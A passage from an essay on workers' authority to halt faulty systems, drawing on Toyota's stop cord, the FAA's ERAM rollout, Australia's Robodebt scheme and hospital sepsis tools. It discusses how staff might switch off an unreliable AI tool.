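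Stopping work can also harm patients. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004. They estimated that patients admitted during a strike were about 19 percent more likely to die in hospital. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Stranger's *Do Nurse Strikes Have Killer Consequences?* (2010), that strikes might still improve hospitals in the long run. Nurses who switch off a sepsis tool are still there to look after patients, so the harm should be much smaller, provided that they have another way to find sepsis.

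### The cord

The best-known example of stop authority is the cord above Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a loose part or falls behind pulls it, a light comes on, and a team leader comes over to help. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the worker's section, the line keeps moving; otherwise it stops. A pull is therefore mainly a call for help, and most pulls disrupt production very little.

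Management writers often compare Toyota's plant in Kentucky, where workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week in the 2000s, with a new Ford truck plant in Michigan, where workers pulled it about twice a week. The difference in faults was not nearly that large. The writers usually explain the gap by saying that Ford's workers did not trust their managers to welcome the interruption.

The history of a factory in Fremont, California, suggests that such habits can change. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bitter labour relations. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together two years later, hired mostly the same workers, kept the union and installed the cord. Within a few years its cars had about as few defects as those from one of Toyota's plants in Japan. Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the layout of the line, so nobody can say how much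 of the improvement came from the cord.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, copied the idea in 2002. Its rules require any employee who sees something likely to harm a patient to report it at once and stop whatever is causing the danger. Staff sent a few alerts a month in the first year and hundreds a month by the end of the decade. As with the miners' minor injuries, the rise probably had more to do with people's willingness to speak up than with greater danger.

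The system could not help when nobody saw a reason to use it. In 2004, staff at the hospital injected a patient, Mary McClinton, with antiseptic instead of X-ray dye, and she died. Both liquids were clear and in unlabelled containers. An AI tool's wrong answer also often looks like a right one.

Formal stop authority also fails when people are afraid to use it. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the right to stop work in April 2010, when an explosion there killed 11 people. In a survey of crews on the owner's rigs shortly before the explosion, 46 percent thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fear was probably not the only obstacle. Experienced men on the rig had a plausible explanation for an abnormal pressure test on the well, so a worker who wanted to stop would have had to argue with them.

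Nurses report similar difficulties. In a 2010 survey by two American nursing associations and VitalSmarts, a training company, 85 percent of nurses said that a checklist or other safety tool had warned them of a problem they might otherwise have missed. But 58 percent had been in a situation where they felt unsafe speaking up or could not get others to listen. VitalSmarts sells courses in difficult conversations, and nurses who had had such experiences were probably more likely to reply.

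### Air traffic control

ERAM is the computer system that American controllers use to direct aircraft at high altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered it in 2002 and planned to have it running at all 20 control centres by the end of 2010. Until June 2005, the FAA permanently assigned controllers to the offices that develop its major systems. It ended the arrangement because of budget constraints and other reasons, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. GAO had found that projects often missed their targets partly because future users had too little part in developing the systems. AVweb's *FAA Sends Controllers Home, NATCA Protests* reports that the decision affected nine controllers, whose projects included en route modernisation.

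In 2009, the FAA asked the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), to help introduce ERAM. By then ERAM's requirements were "set in stone", according to NATCA's *World ATM Congress* (2017).

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) reports that the FAA accepted the ERAM software after laboratory tests that did not reproduce real conditions. At the first two sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle, ERAM sometimes attached one aircraft's flight data to another. Controllers could see this fault on their screens and had to re-enter the data by hand while directing traffic. But senior programme officials withheld bad news from their superiors, and until December 2009 the FAA reported that ERAM was on or ahead of schedule.

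After one failed test at Salt Lake City delayed flights in neighbouring regions, NATCA called for a halt to tests on live traffic until it had a formal process for working with the FAA (AVweb's *NATCA, FAA Spar Over NextGen Implementation Snags*). The FAA replied that such tests were meant to find bugs. In 2011 an independent safety team identified 17 hazards and concluded that ERAM was not ready for other sites, but the FAA declared it ready. Joint FAA and NATCA working groups then called for a halt. The FAA, which was also waiting for late software, cancelled plans to start at three more sites, and the two sides agreed on 117 issues to address first.

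The delay turned out to be valuable. That November, tests of an emergency repair revealed a critical defect that had been in the software for at least a year and could have caused failures at the new sites if they had already been running ERAM. The FAA paused the rollout again in 2012 after starting limited use at seven more sites. The Inspector General called the second pause prudent because Seattle had two more critical failures that spring.

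The controllers also influenced how fast the FAA withdrew a safeguard. The agency had planned to remove a separate backup system once ERAM was fully running. Many controllers, technicians and testers objected, the independent safety team agreed that ERAM needed a different kind of backup, and the FAA modified the old one and kept it. The objectors' caution was reasonable, because ERAM had seven failures from 2014 onwards, including one in August 2015 that seriously disrupted air traffic.

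The Inspector General's reports give the controllers' formal role little credit for the recovery. The 2012 report records the working groups' call for a halt, but it credits new programme managers with improving decisions and communication. The follow-up, *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM* (2013), found ERAM in full or part-time use at 16 of the 20 centres but did not attribute this to controllers' involvement. It presents controllers mainly as critics, who complained that the FAA had become too driven by its schedule and was delaying fixes that some sites needed, relabelling them as "enhancements".

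NATCA, the controllers' union, credits both itself and the FAA for ERAM's recovery. *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Completion of Major NextGen Foundational Technology* (2015) describes a national team, with a union representative and a manager from each of the 20 centres, that shared solutions as problems arose. The last centre switched over fully in 2015, more than four years late. ERAM might have recovered without the team, because the FAA had also replaced managers and spent nearly $16 million a month on corrections in the first half of 2011. The case for the controllers rests mostly on the halt in 2011, when working groups that included them correctly disagreed with the FAA's official position on ERAM.

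### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used tax records to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year and calculate a debt for the months when she had earned nothing.

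The scheme also removed human checks. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, but Robodebt made people prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old. By late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year. The scheme began in 2015 and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. It harmed more than 500,000 people, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

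Colleen Taylor, who checked debts at the welfare agency Centrelink, recognised the fault in individual cases and told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Before the scheme began, another official had warned in an email that existing law and policy did not support the change, but later drafts softened the warning. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, saw "no rationale" for how the debts arose. Staff who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended, as Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

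The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, concluded that Taylor was "absolutely correct in the points she made", according to the Goulburn Post. The public service union, the CPSU, says frontline workers who spoke out faced indifference, pressure to keep quiet and even threats. A later public service investigation found that the department's culture did not encourage critical discussion, SBS reports.

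One of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) encouraged senior managers to spend time serving the public. That could help managers understand what staff see, but it would not have been enough by itself, because Taylor had explained the problem clearly and the scheme still continued for nearly four more years.

A right for individual officers to override the system would have helped only some people. Officers could have cancelled a debt when somebody disputed it and had the evidence. But the notices went out automatically, and people who paid without disputing them would never have reached an officer, so stopping the harm required power over the whole scheme.

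### Stopping an AI tool

Frontline staff noticed serious faults in both computer systems. With ERAM, the FAA agreed to halt the rollout, partly on the advice of working groups that included controllers. At Centrelink, objections went to managers who could ignore them. The comparison suggests that authority matters, but neither case shows how often frontline warnings are right. People remember Taylor because a court and a public inquiry agreed with her, whereas staff objections to systems that worked don't lead to inquiries.

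The faults were also unusually easy to see. A controller could tell when a label belonged to another aircraft, and Taylor could compare a debt with a payslip. Doctors in the planted-error experiments had no such simple way to check the AI's advice.

| Workplace | Who a fault harms | Can one worker see it? | What workers fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine | The miners | Often | Nothing, so the section stands idle |
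| Toyota's line | The car's buyer | Usually | Nothing, so the line waits |
| ERAM | Passengers | Often, on the screen | The old system, while it still works |
| Robodebt | People on benefits | Yes, with payslips | Manual checks |
| Sepsis alerts | Patients | A missed case sometimes, a higher error rate rarely | The checklist, if the hospital kept it |

The harm from a mistaken stop depends largely on what staff use instead of the tool. On the earlier figures, adding a sound sepsis tool to the checklist prevents seven missed cases a year in each ward. If nurses wrongly switched the tool off for a day, they would miss one extra case for roughly every 50 stops. If the hospital had scrapped the checklist and nobody brought it back for the day, they would miss about one extra case for every ten stops. A hospital that keeps the checklist can therefore let nurses stop the tool on weaker evidence.

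Fallbacks also become harder to use over time. While the FAA repaired ERAM, the technicians who maintained the 40-year-old system it was replacing were retiring, and the agency had trouble finding people to train their replacements. Nurses who had not used a checklist for three years might also struggle to go back to it.

Toyota sends somebody each time a worker pulls the cord, and workplaces that use AI could easily do the same. A nurse who reported that an AI tool had missed a sepsis case could get an answer the same day from someone able to switch it off. The tool would stay off in her ward until that person had looked into the case, so a manager could not keep it running by assuring her that it was working as intended, which was the answer Centrelink's staff got.

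The miners' own stake in safety is harder to reproduce. Miners risk their lives if they ignore a bad roof, while a nurse who ignores a bad tool puts her patients at risk and may avoid an argument. A stop cord also wouldn't reveal that a tool is missing slightly more patients than it did last year. To catch and act on that, the hospital would need to count missed cases across all its wards and agree in advance how many would be enough to stop using the tool.
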